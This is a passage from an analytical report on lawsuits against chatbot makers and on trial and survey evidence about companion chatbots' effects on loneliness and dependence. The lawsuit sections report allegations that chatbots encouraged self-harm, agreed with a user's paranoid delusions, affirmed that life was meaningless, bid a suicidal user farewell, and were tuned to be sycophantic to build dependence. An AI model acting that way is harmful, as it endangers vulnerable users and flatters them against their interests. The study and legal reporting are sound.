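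In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case brought by Soelberg's estate. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he decided that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims in the federal case. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

In another case, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence depends heavily on what was in the chats, and would be weaker in a case where the company's own software had repeatedly flagged the danger.

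### Google's Gemini and suits by states

Google, which was a defendant in Garcia because of its ties to Character.AI, now also faces claims about its own chatbot. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported in November on allegations that Gemini had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, and newly unredacted passages of the lawsuit appeared in October. The state alleges that in 2025 characters encouraged users to harm themselves or stop eating, and that in March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to report a character that had told them to kill themselves. If the email is genuine, it is evidence that the company received a warning, which a chat log alone would not provide. The circumstances of the exchanges are unclear, and the state says some of the users were children but does not give their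 ages. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour, but this is weak evidence about 2025 because the company has since added safeguards and restricted open-ended chats for minors. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

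On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it wants to hold Altman personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and create dependence.

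Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent investigations. Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman in October under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public may not need to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death, which is the hardest question in the families' suits.

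No court has yet found a company liable in any of these cases.

### What the records have in common

The alleged events follow a similar pattern, although the people were very different.

| Person | Length of use, as alleged | Isolation, as alleged | Validation, as alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer, 14 | Ten months | Withdrew to his room and left his team | The character returned his love and asked him to be faithful |
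| Adam Raine, 16 | Several months | Treated ChatGPT as a "confidant and therapist" | ChatGPT affirmed that life was meaningless |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | Hundreds of hours | Believed his mother was spying on him | ChatGPT agreed about the spying |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | Three months | Came to believe he would suffer in society | ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering |

The plaintiffs also say the chatbots or their makers failed to connect people with real help. For example, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the last conversation of Zane Shamblin, whose family is also suing OpenAI. When he indicated at about 4 a.m. that it was time to end his life, ChatGPT allegedly sent an affectionate farewell.

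These similarities fit the research on sycophancy and long contexts, and it is hard to dismiss so many detailed accounts as coincidence. But isolation can cause heavy chatbot use as well as result from it. The pattern also partly reflects which cases reach court. Lawyers choose clients whose stories support a claim, and some publicly seek them. A page by Edelson (2026), the Raine family's law firm, lists its chatbot cases and who else may have a claim. A family whose child talked to a chatbot only twice before dying by suicide would be much less likely to sue.

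Descriptions of the same record vary widely in Mathias's case. In the press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, his father refers to "a few conversations" over three months, while one of the lawyers refers to "months of philosophical conversations". The father's phrase suggests that ChatGPT influenced Mathias alarmingly quickly, whereas the lawyer's suggests that it did so relentlessly. His father also told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count does not show whether Mathias or ChatGPT kept returning to the subject.

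Plaintiffs and companies each quote the messages that help their case. In the Stanford logs, chatbots answered suicidal messages by discouraging self-harm far more often than by encouraging it. From a log like that, a family's lawyer could quote several shocking replies and a company's lawyer could quote dozens of caring ones, all real. To judge between them, a jury would need the whole conversation, including the ordinary messages that neither side quoted.

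## Randomised trials of effects on users

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who talks to a chatbot and who does something else, then compare the groups. They can therefore observe how similar people fare without the chatbot, whereas a jury deciding whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death has to imagine that person's life without it.

### What random assignment adds

Let Y₁ be how lonely a person would be after a month with a companion chatbot, and Y₀ how lonely the same person would be after a month without one. The effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀, but nobody can observe both. A survey can only compare people who chose a chatbot with people who didn't:

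mean Y₁ of users − mean Y₀ of non-users = mean effect on users + (mean Y₀ of users − mean Y₀ of non-users)

The part in brackets is the difference that would have existed anyway, and it may be large, because lonely people have more reason to try a companion. Suppose users would have scored 55 out of 100 for loneliness without the chatbot, non-users score 40, and the chatbot lowers users' loneliness by 5 points. Users then score 50, which is still 10 points lonelier than non-users, so a survey could make a helpful product look harmful. Random assignment makes the part in brackets zero on average, even for differences nobody measured.

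Random assignment helps make groups comparable, but only the groups it creates. Researchers may randomly assign people to a chatbot, but participants usually decide how long to talk to it. If those who talk more end up lonelier, the cause may be some other difference between them and those who talk less. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. Measuring the effect of time spent would require assigning it at random, and none of the trials below assigned people different daily amounts of time with the same chatbot.

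### Fifteen minutes of relief

The most favourable results come from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a companion chatbot called Jessie (built on GPT-3), talking to another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group talked to Jessie after being told it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after.

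| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot presented as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot helped about as much as a stranger did. The researchers also concluded that it worked better than YouTube, where the fall in loneliness was not statistically significant. But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not establish a difference between the two. The published test statistics imply that the chatbot reduced loneliness by 3.7 points more than YouTube, with a margin of error of about 4.7, so chance could explain the gap. Its advantage over doing nothing was 11.7 points, far outside the margin of error, but partly because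 sitting alone for 15 minutes made people lonelier.

The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited for failing a comprehension check. Most of these had misunderstood a question about the order of the survey, and the results held when the researchers put them back in. A more serious problem is that the group with the disguised chatbot was no longer a random selection. The analysis dropped the 63% who realised it was a machine, and the group also included people who had waited a minute without finding a human partner.

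In a second experiment, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only filled in a short daily survey. The dropout rate was 23% in the chatbot group and 14% in the control group, so some people who disliked the chatbot may have left. The researchers checked whether the dropouts affected the results and found that the chatbot consistently reduced loneliness over the week.

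Their key comparison, however, was between loneliness before and after using the chatbot. A person could feel better after every chat for a week and still be as lonely as ever on the eighth day. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, described the benefit as "momentary relief from loneliness", which fits the evidence.

### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

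Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether such relief accumulates over time. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. The students answered a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

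Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. Those who texted Sam did no better than those who kept a journal, although they felt less negative after their chats than the journal writers did after writing. This is consistent with the short-term relief reported by De Freitas and colleagues, but suggests that the relief fades.

The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain the result. Li suggests that students benefited from being able to care for someone else, and students did express more empathy towards a person than towards Sam. But the trial did not vary how much support students gave, so this remains a hypothesis. A fellow student also has practical advantages, such as being able to join them for lunch.

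Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, adds that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and a third of the students in that group later exchanged contact details. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with a possible new friend, which is fair for a student on a busy campus but less relevant to a housebound person who has nobody to text. Most participants were not very lonely to begin with, which left little loneliness for the chatbot to reduce.

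### Replika against word games

Unlike Sam, which was made for research, Replika is a commercial companion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. The games were a sensible comparison because they also involve typing alone into an app that encourages people to come back. Time-stamped screenshots from participants showed that they did their task on 6.6 days a week on average.

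Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a score based on 18 questions about belonging and satisfaction with relationships. This is only weak evidence that Replika has no effect, because a trial with groups of 78 and 77 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. There could still have been a modest benefit or harm.

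The one difference was that, after one and two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to (about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.5 for the players). The chatbot may have made them want more conversation, or the result may have been due to chance, since the gap had disappeared by day 21 and the researchers tested five outcomes at several points.

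Guingrich and Graziano also found that people with a stronger desire for company on day 1 later attributed more humanlike qualities, such as consciousness and feelings, to Replika (correlation 0.40). Those who saw it as more humanlike said it had affected their social lives more (correlation 0.52). Loneliness at the start did not predict how humanlike people found it.

The researchers combined these links in a mediation model, which estimates how much of the connection between two things runs through a third. If a is the link from wanting company to seeing the chatbot as human, and b is the link from there to its perceived social impact, then

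indirect effect = a × b = 0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

Seeing the chatbot as human accounted for a little over half of the total link (0.29) between wanting company and perceived impact.

The trial randomised who used Replika, but did not randomise users' desire for company or how human they thought the chatbot was. The links between these traits and the outcomes are therefore only associations, as are the links with hours of use. Players who attributed more of a mind to the word games also reported larger social effects, with a correlation of 0.33, so some people may just give higher answers to such questions. Users who saw Replika as more human reported more positive effects on their relationships, but this perception had no significant link with their social health scores. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about changes in users' friendships than about their beliefs.

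### The OpenAI–MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and for one of three types of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the user liked). This made nine groups of about 109 people each. The trial compared these groups with one another and had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 a day per person.

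The four outcomes were loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the first version of the paper (March 2025), the researchers reported that participants were on average less lonely after the four weeks. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so we cannot tell whether ChatGPT was responsible.

That version also reported small effects of the assigned conditions. The voice modes at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavier users. Compared with free conversation, personal topics slightly increased loneliness and tended to lower dependence. In tests of whether conversation type changed the link between daily use and the outcomes, the largest coefficient was 0.05, for non-personal topics and socialising.

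The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the conditions on any of the four outcomes. This conclusion is safer because running many tests makes false positives likely. Comparing two modes and two conversation types with a reference group on four outcomes takes 16 tests. If the conditions had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The first analysis included many more than 16 tests.

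In both versions, people who spent more time with ChatGPT had worse outcomes in every condition. This is the trial's best-known finding, but it does not rest on random assignment, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for each person's scores at the start, which addresses the simplest objection, that people who were already lonelier used the chatbot more. They could not rule out that people who became lonelier during the month then used it more.

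Participants also spent little time with the chatbot. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and nobody averaged as much as 28. A few extra minutes a day probably had little effect on how often people saw their friends, and were more likely a sign of something else in their lives.

### Varying how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

The UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran a larger trial in which chance decided how friendly the chatbot was. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, first found a direction in the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship. A model pushed along it jokes, expresses feelings, talks about itself and shows an interest in the user. If h is the model's activations and v is this direction, the researchers replaced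 h with

h + λv

where λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally, at +1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Unlike a written instruction, users cannot easily talk the model out of this setting.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ. They also randomised whether participants discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier chats. Participants talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of those who started, 89% finished.

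At first people found the warmer chatbots (λ above 0) more engaging than the colder ones (λ below 0), by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had grown used to the warm chatbots and begun to like the cold ones. They never rated the warm chatbots as significantly more helpful. A company that tests a new personality for a day would therefore overestimate how much people will like it after a month.

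Averaged over the month, users of the warm chatbots scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended, a possible sign of emotional dependence. This sadness increased over the four weeks for all users, and slightly faster with the warmer chatbots, but most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose their chatbot. Over the same period, users felt less and less understood by their chatbot. The warm chatbots also increased people's interest in having an AI companion in future by about 6 points.

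Attachment was highest at λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. A company that kept adjusting its chatbot to please users would probably end up near the level that produces the most attachment, even without intending to. The chatbot's memory had little effect on most outcomes.

The greater attachment did not come with better mental health. At the end of the month, the warm and cold groups had the same score for emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and well-being, to within about 0.05 standard deviations. Their social health, based on loneliness and social ties, did not differ significantly either. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, or roughly the difference between the 50th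 and 48th percentiles.

Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so these results compare kinds of chatbot. To estimate roughly what would have happened without one, Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study of 1,506 people who talked to a chatbot only once. People who had discussed emotional topics for a month ended up no better off than the people in that study. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, but the result suggests that the daily talks about feelings did little good or harm.

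Participants in the month-long study were also more likely to say goodbye to the chatbot than those in the single-chat study. After a month, 44% chose to say goodbye when given the option, although this took extra time. The paper describes them as twice as likely to do so, but its figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio. This implies that about 28% said goodbye after a single chat, so the month-long participants were about 1.6 times as likely to do so.

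The researchers also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. This figure sounds worse than it is, because wanting increased in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The comparison between groups is more useful because participants were assigned to them at random. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. For every 11 people given a warm chatbot and emotional topics instead of a cold one and policy topics, about one more did.

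### Five weeks of emotional use

For *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters for at least 10 minutes a day, while 60 others used the internet and AI as usual. This is a different team from the one that modelled delusional spirals.

It is unclear whether this study was a randomised trial. The researchers balanced the groups by gender, mental health conditions and earlier AI use, but mention distributing people randomly only when describing how they balanced AI use. The groups also had similar loneliness and impulsivity scores, which is reassuring, but they may still have differed in traits that were not measured. The researchers call the study exploratory, and about a quarter of the participants dropped out.

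Attachment to the chatbot rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the other group. These figures average each person's percentage change on a five-point scale, where moving from 1 to 2 counts as a 100% increase. The average score at the end was still 2.58, on the "disagree" side of the midpoint, though 40% of the active group agreed that they felt attached. One participant wrote of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

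Dependence on AI, measured by symptoms such as withdrawal and loss of control, rose by about 9% in both groups. The active group also did not agree more strongly than the other group that AI had reduced their time with friends and family. The attachment result is fairly uncertain because it was one of 20 comparisons and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 64 points. But it agrees with the larger British trial, in which people grew more attached without becoming noticeably worse off.

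### The trials compared

| Study | Length | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 15 minutes | A person, YouTube or nothing | Loneliness straight afterwards | Fell about as much as with a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily sessions | 7 days | Short daily survey | Loneliness before and after use | Fell |
| UBC Psychology | 2 weeks | A fellow student or a journal | Loneliness on day 15 | No better than a journal; only texting a student helped |
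| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | Loneliness and social health | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other modes and topics | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | No significant effect of mode or topic in the revised paper |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder chatbots | Attachment, emotional and social health | More attachment, no difference in health |
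| Chandra and colleagues (random assignment unclear) | 5 weeks | Usual use of AI | Attachment and dependence | More attachment, no difference in dependence |

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers questioned participants. People tend to feel better just after a chat, but about the same as everyone else some weeks later. In the British trial, even the immediate lift in mood from a warm chatbot shrank from session to session.

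No trial lasted longer than five weeks, so none could measure habits that take a year to form. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults for 12 months, but it was a survey and did not assign anyone to a chatbot.

A trial's result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Using a chatbot looks better than sitting in silence for 15 minutes, about as good as writing in a journal or doing a crossword, and worse than talking to a possible friend. For real users, the right comparison is whatever they would otherwise have done with the time, such as sleeping, scrolling through videos or phoning a sister.

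The participants were mostly people whom researchers paid to use a chatbot they had not chosen. Someone who chooses to design a partner on Replika and returns every night might gain more from it or find it harder to stop. Participants in the month-long OpenAI–MIT trial also used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, compared with 80 minutes for Character.AI users, according to the company's chief executive. A trial could come closer to real use by recruiting people as they sign up for a companion app and asking a randomly chosen half to wait a month.

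An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a warm chatbot made 2% of its users worse by one standard deviation and left the rest unchanged, average emotional health would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, well within the British trial's margin of 0.05. If the total benefit to some users equalled the total harm to others, the average would not change. Researchers can look for vulnerable groups, but they need about four times as many people to measure the difference in effect between two halves of a sample as precisely as the overall effect.

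Two findings hint at which users companion chatbots might harm. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, participants who trusted the chatbot more and were more drawn to it became more dependent on it. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users who have few social ties and seek emotional support from a companion. Neither finding comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. A trial that recruited only isolated or distressed people would give better evidence, but it would need close monitoring and a rule for stopping early because it could severely harm participants.

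## Surveys that follow users over months

The trials lasted five weeks at most, so most evidence about longer periods comes from surveys that question the same people again months later. The people surveyed use chatbots more realistically than trial participants do, but it is harder to tell whether the chatbot changed them.

The displacement hypothesis is that time with a chatbot replaces time with other people and leaves users lonelier. Researchers made the same argument about the internet in the 1990s. The opposing stimulation hypothesis is that a chatbot helps people build or improve human relationships, for example by giving a shy person practice.

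Heavy users may also be lonelier than others because lonely people seek out companion chatbots (reverse causation), or because something else, such as a divorce, causes both the loneliness and the heavy use. Surveying the same people again helps to separate these explanations, because chatbot use that began in June cannot have caused loneliness in March.

### A year with Character.AI users

Zhang and colleagues recruited 1,182 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had used Character.AI for more than a month, and half for more than a year, so the study provides little evidence about how these relationships began. An average of 362 days later, 439 of the participants answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using the chatbots.

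The researchers measured intensity of use by combining daily time spent, the number of chatbots a user could confide in, and agreement with statements about routine and attachment. Their well-being score averaged six answers about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

Intense use at the start predicted intense use a year later, with a coefficient of 0.43. Other things being equal, someone one standard deviation above average at the start would be expected to be 0.43 standard deviations above average at the end. Early intensity also predicted later companionship use (0.32) and self-disclosure (0.28), even after the researchers allowed for earlier levels of both.

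Zhang and colleagues conclude that different kinds of engagement reinforce one another, but the evidence is stronger that intense use leads to companionship than the reverse. People who initially named companionship as their main reason for using the app used it more intensely a year later, by 0.40 standard deviations. But when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions of their relationships, the link almost disappeared (0.03).

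### From early use to later well-being

The researchers then used a path model, a set of linked equations in which each coefficient describes one step between two measures. Without the controls for age, gender and other characteristics, the main equations are

U₂ = a × U₁

W₂ = r × W₁ + b × U₂ + c × U₁

where U is chatbot use, W is well-being, and 1 and 2 are the two surveys. The direct link between early use and later well-being is c, and the indirect link through continued use is a × b.

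For intensity, c was −0.03 and not statistically significant. The indirect link was 0.42 × −0.08, or about −0.03. The indirect link was −0.02 for self-disclosure and also for companionship as people themselves described it. When the researchers measured companionship by asking people why they used the app, the indirect link was −0.01 and not significant.

These numbers are very small. If two people start out equally happy but one is a standard deviation higher in intensity of use, an indirect link of −0.03 predicts that the heavier user will end up 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being, about the difference between the 50th percentile and the 49th. That is roughly 0.04 of a point on the seven-point scale, too little for a friend to notice. By comparison, the coefficient for earlier well-being (r) was 0.75.

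To test whether chatbot use displaces time with people, Zhang and colleagues added in-person time with others to their analysis. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with others (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of −0.02 between use at the second survey and well-being. Including the step from early use to later use shrinks it to about −0.01.

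The abstract states that lower in-person contact "mainly" explained the links between chatbot use and well-being, but the paper's coefficients do not support this. In-person contact accounted for −0.02 of the link between intensity of use and well-being, a little over a quarter of the total. The remaining −0.06 was not statistically significant, which is probably why the paper discounts it, but it is still the larger part of the estimate.

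### Missing participants and simultaneous answers

Of the original participants, 63% did not take the second survey. Most of them had left Prolific, so the researchers could not contact them. That is less worrying than if they had refused to answer questions about Character.AI, but they were still not a random group. People who used the chatbots more intensely at the start, who were the most important to follow, were less likely to return, as were those with higher well-being. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each additional standard deviation of intensity.

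To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used a method named after the economist James Heckman. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from their original answers and the number of Prolific tasks they had completed successfully. They turned this chance into a correction term

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

where z is the person's score for how likely they were to return, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area to its left, which equals the chance of returning. For someone with a 90% chance λ is about 0.2, and for someone with a 20% chance it is 1.4. Including λ in the equations helps to separate the effect of chatbot use from the effect of who came back.

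The number of completed tasks is useful here because it strongly predicts who will return but has little obvious connection with well-being. However, the correction cannot account for causes of dropout that nobody measured. Two people may give the same answers in the first survey, and then one may leave Prolific after a breakdown and the other after finding a better job.

Self-report adds more uncertainty. Participants estimated their in-person contact over the past week by choosing one of six answers, from less than 10 minutes a day to more than 3 hours. Someone in low spirits might remember less contact than they had.

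The most serious problem is timing. The second survey measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being at the same time, and the first did not measure in-person contact. We therefore do not know whether heavy users had begun to see less of other people or had always seen little of them. If a man's closest friend moved away eight months into the study, he might see fewer people, feel worse and chat more in the evenings. His answers would support the displacement hypothesis even though the chatbot had not caused him to see fewer people.

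The researchers tried to address the timing by simulating use at points between the surveys, as a weighted mixture of the first and second answers. Use was still linked to lower well-being at every weighting, but the link weakened as the first answers were given more weight. It was therefore weakest for the use that definitely came before the well-being it was meant to explain. Recent use may matter more than use a year ago, but reverse causation would produce the same pattern.

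### How attachment forms

A year between surveys is too long to show how people first become attached. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI. They proposed that users first form an idea of what the chatbot can do, then feel socially involved with it, then engage and confide more, and finally become attached or dependent.

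When the researchers considered all their measures together, three were most consistently linked to attachment: "agency" (how far users thought the chatbot could plan, remember and communicate), a feeling of being with a friend, and engagement in the conversation. How human the chatbot seemed predicted attachment less consistently than agency did.

The survey cannot establish the order of the stages, because everyone answered all the questions at once. Hwang and colleagues tested 840 versions of the sequence with different measures, and all were statistically significant except those involving the tone of what users disclosed. This uniformity suggests that people who were fond of their companion gave high answers to almost every question. About half the sequences also remained significant when the researchers swapped the two middle stages.

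In the second part, 110 of these users talked once a week to a plain research chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions. After four weeks, 84 remained. In the first week they rated the new chatbot much like their own companion on many measures, presumably because they carried over their expectations. On a seven-point scale, the gap in attachment between the two chatbots was 0.30 points in week 1, 0.79 in week 2, 0.37 in week 3 and 0.24 in week 4.

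People who already have a companion can therefore come to like another one within a month, even if it has no name, face or backstory. The researchers call their chatbot "design-agnostic", though its instructions did tell it to be an AI companion. The people who dropped out may have liked it least, and their leaving would also have narrowed the gap.

The gap in withdrawal (how troubled people would be without the chatbot) hardly changed, going from 0.65 points in week 1 to 0.64 in week 4. Withdrawal is the measure closest to emotional dependence, so the study is better evidence that attachment can transfer quickly than that dependence can.

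Hwang and colleagues projected that most of the narrowing gaps would close after two to four more sessions. This is doubtful because they assumed that a U-shaped curve fitted to a few weeks of answers would continue. If their curve for attachment did continue, within eight weeks people would be almost three points more attached to the research chatbot than to their own companion.

### Motives and later problematic use

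Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, looked for warning signs in people's reasons for using AI. A year after the five-week study of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Pi, they sent its 149 participants a new survey, and 114 answered. At the end of the original study, these people had rated four motives: escaping stress or problems, relieving loneliness, being entertained, and getting practical help.

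All four motives predicted problematic use. The second column of the table shows how many points higher people scored for problematic use, on a scale from 1 to 5, for each standard deviation increase in a motive. The other columns show how much of each link could run through emotional use (managing feelings or overcoming difficulties) or through how often people used AI. These shares come from separate calculations, so they need not add up to 100%.

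| Motive in 2024 | Extra points for problematic use in 2025 | Share through emotional use | Share through frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 0.33 | 77% | 22% |
| Escape | 0.31 | 52% | 17% |
| Entertainment | 0.29 | 57% | 19% |
| Practical | 0.20 | 94% | 39% |

The sample was too small to rank the motives reliably. Serious problems were rare. The average score was 1.62, and only seven people scored above the midpoint, so the study mostly compares people with no problem to people with a slight one.

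Suh and colleagues conclude that what people use AI for matters more than how often they use it, and that even people who use it for practical tasks may be at risk if they gradually shift towards emotional use. This is plausible, and a company could act on it by watching for changes in what people talk about. But the researchers measured emotional use only once, at the same time as problematic use, so they did not observe anyone making this shift.

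The two measures also overlap. The researchers based their measure of problematic use on a scale that covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to using AI "to manage my feelings". Some of the strong correlation between the two measures (0.69) may come from asking similar questions twice. The researchers also did not measure problematic use in 2024, so some people may already have had trouble controlling their use when they described their motives.

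One mildly reassuring result is that people whom the original researchers had asked to discuss emotional topics with a chatbot for five weeks did not report significantly more problematic use a year later than those who had used AI as usual.

### Users who report benefits

Many users believe that a companion has helped them. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students in late 2021, all of whom had used Replika for more than a month. About half described it as a friend or companion, often because it was always available or did not judge them. About 18% reported interactions that resembled therapy, and 24% described positive changes in their lives, such as handling stress better. 37% reported no benefit.

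Thirty students, or 3%, said that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, particularly because they were unprompted. But nobody can know what these students would have done without Replika, and the survey could not include anyone who had died.

The survey also offers some support for the stimulation hypothesis. Among the students outside this group of thirty, 23% said that Replika had stimulated their relationships with people, 8% said it had displaced them, and 69% reported neither effect. Students may have under-reported displacement, because it is easier to notice that a conversation went better after practice than to notice that an invitation never came because they had stopped going out.

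Maples and colleagues invited people at random from a list of app users, which is better than advertising for volunteers. However, they excluded people who had used the app for a month or less, and people who had quit because it upset them were probably less likely to reply. They had no comparison group and surveyed users only once. Replika also worked differently in 2021, when it combined a language model with scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users to crisis lines if they mentioned suicide, so the results may not apply to current companion apps.

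A small experiment supports stimulation more directly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes research in which people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have that conversation than people who used AI for something unrelated. The benefit came from using AI for a specific task, preparing to talk to another person, which differs from using it for nightly companionship.

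### Do lonely people seek companions?

Maples and colleagues found that 90% of the students using Replika were lonely according to the questionnaire they used, and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. They could not tell whether loneliness had first led the students to the app. Stanford HAI reported lower well-being among isolated users who wanted emotional support, but it is similarly unclear whether low well-being had led them to chatbots.

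If researchers measure both loneliness (L) and chatbot use (U) several times, they can test both directions. In its simplest form, the test uses two equations:

L₂ = p × L₁ + q × U₁

U₂ = s × U₁ + t × L₁

If t is positive, lonelier people tend to use chatbots more later than others who started at the same level of use. If q is positive, heavier users tend to become lonelier. Both can be positive, in which case a person's loneliness and chatbot use could keep increasing each other.

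*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* is the most direct test of this kind with adults. Folk and Dunn surveyed people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four surveys. At each survey, between 26% and 30% used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions, so not all of them were using a companion chatbot.

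People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On a broader measure of social connection, people who scored lower later used chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

Dunn's explanation is that emotional isolation changes fairly easily, while a sense of connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves. That could be right, but the researchers measured isolation with a single question and call their analysis exploratory. The evidence that chatbots increase loneliness is therefore weaker than the evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots.

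Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as breakups, house moves and new relationships. These events did not predict more chatbot use, which is some evidence that they don't explain both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Smaller changes, such as gradually losing touch with a friend, could still explain both.

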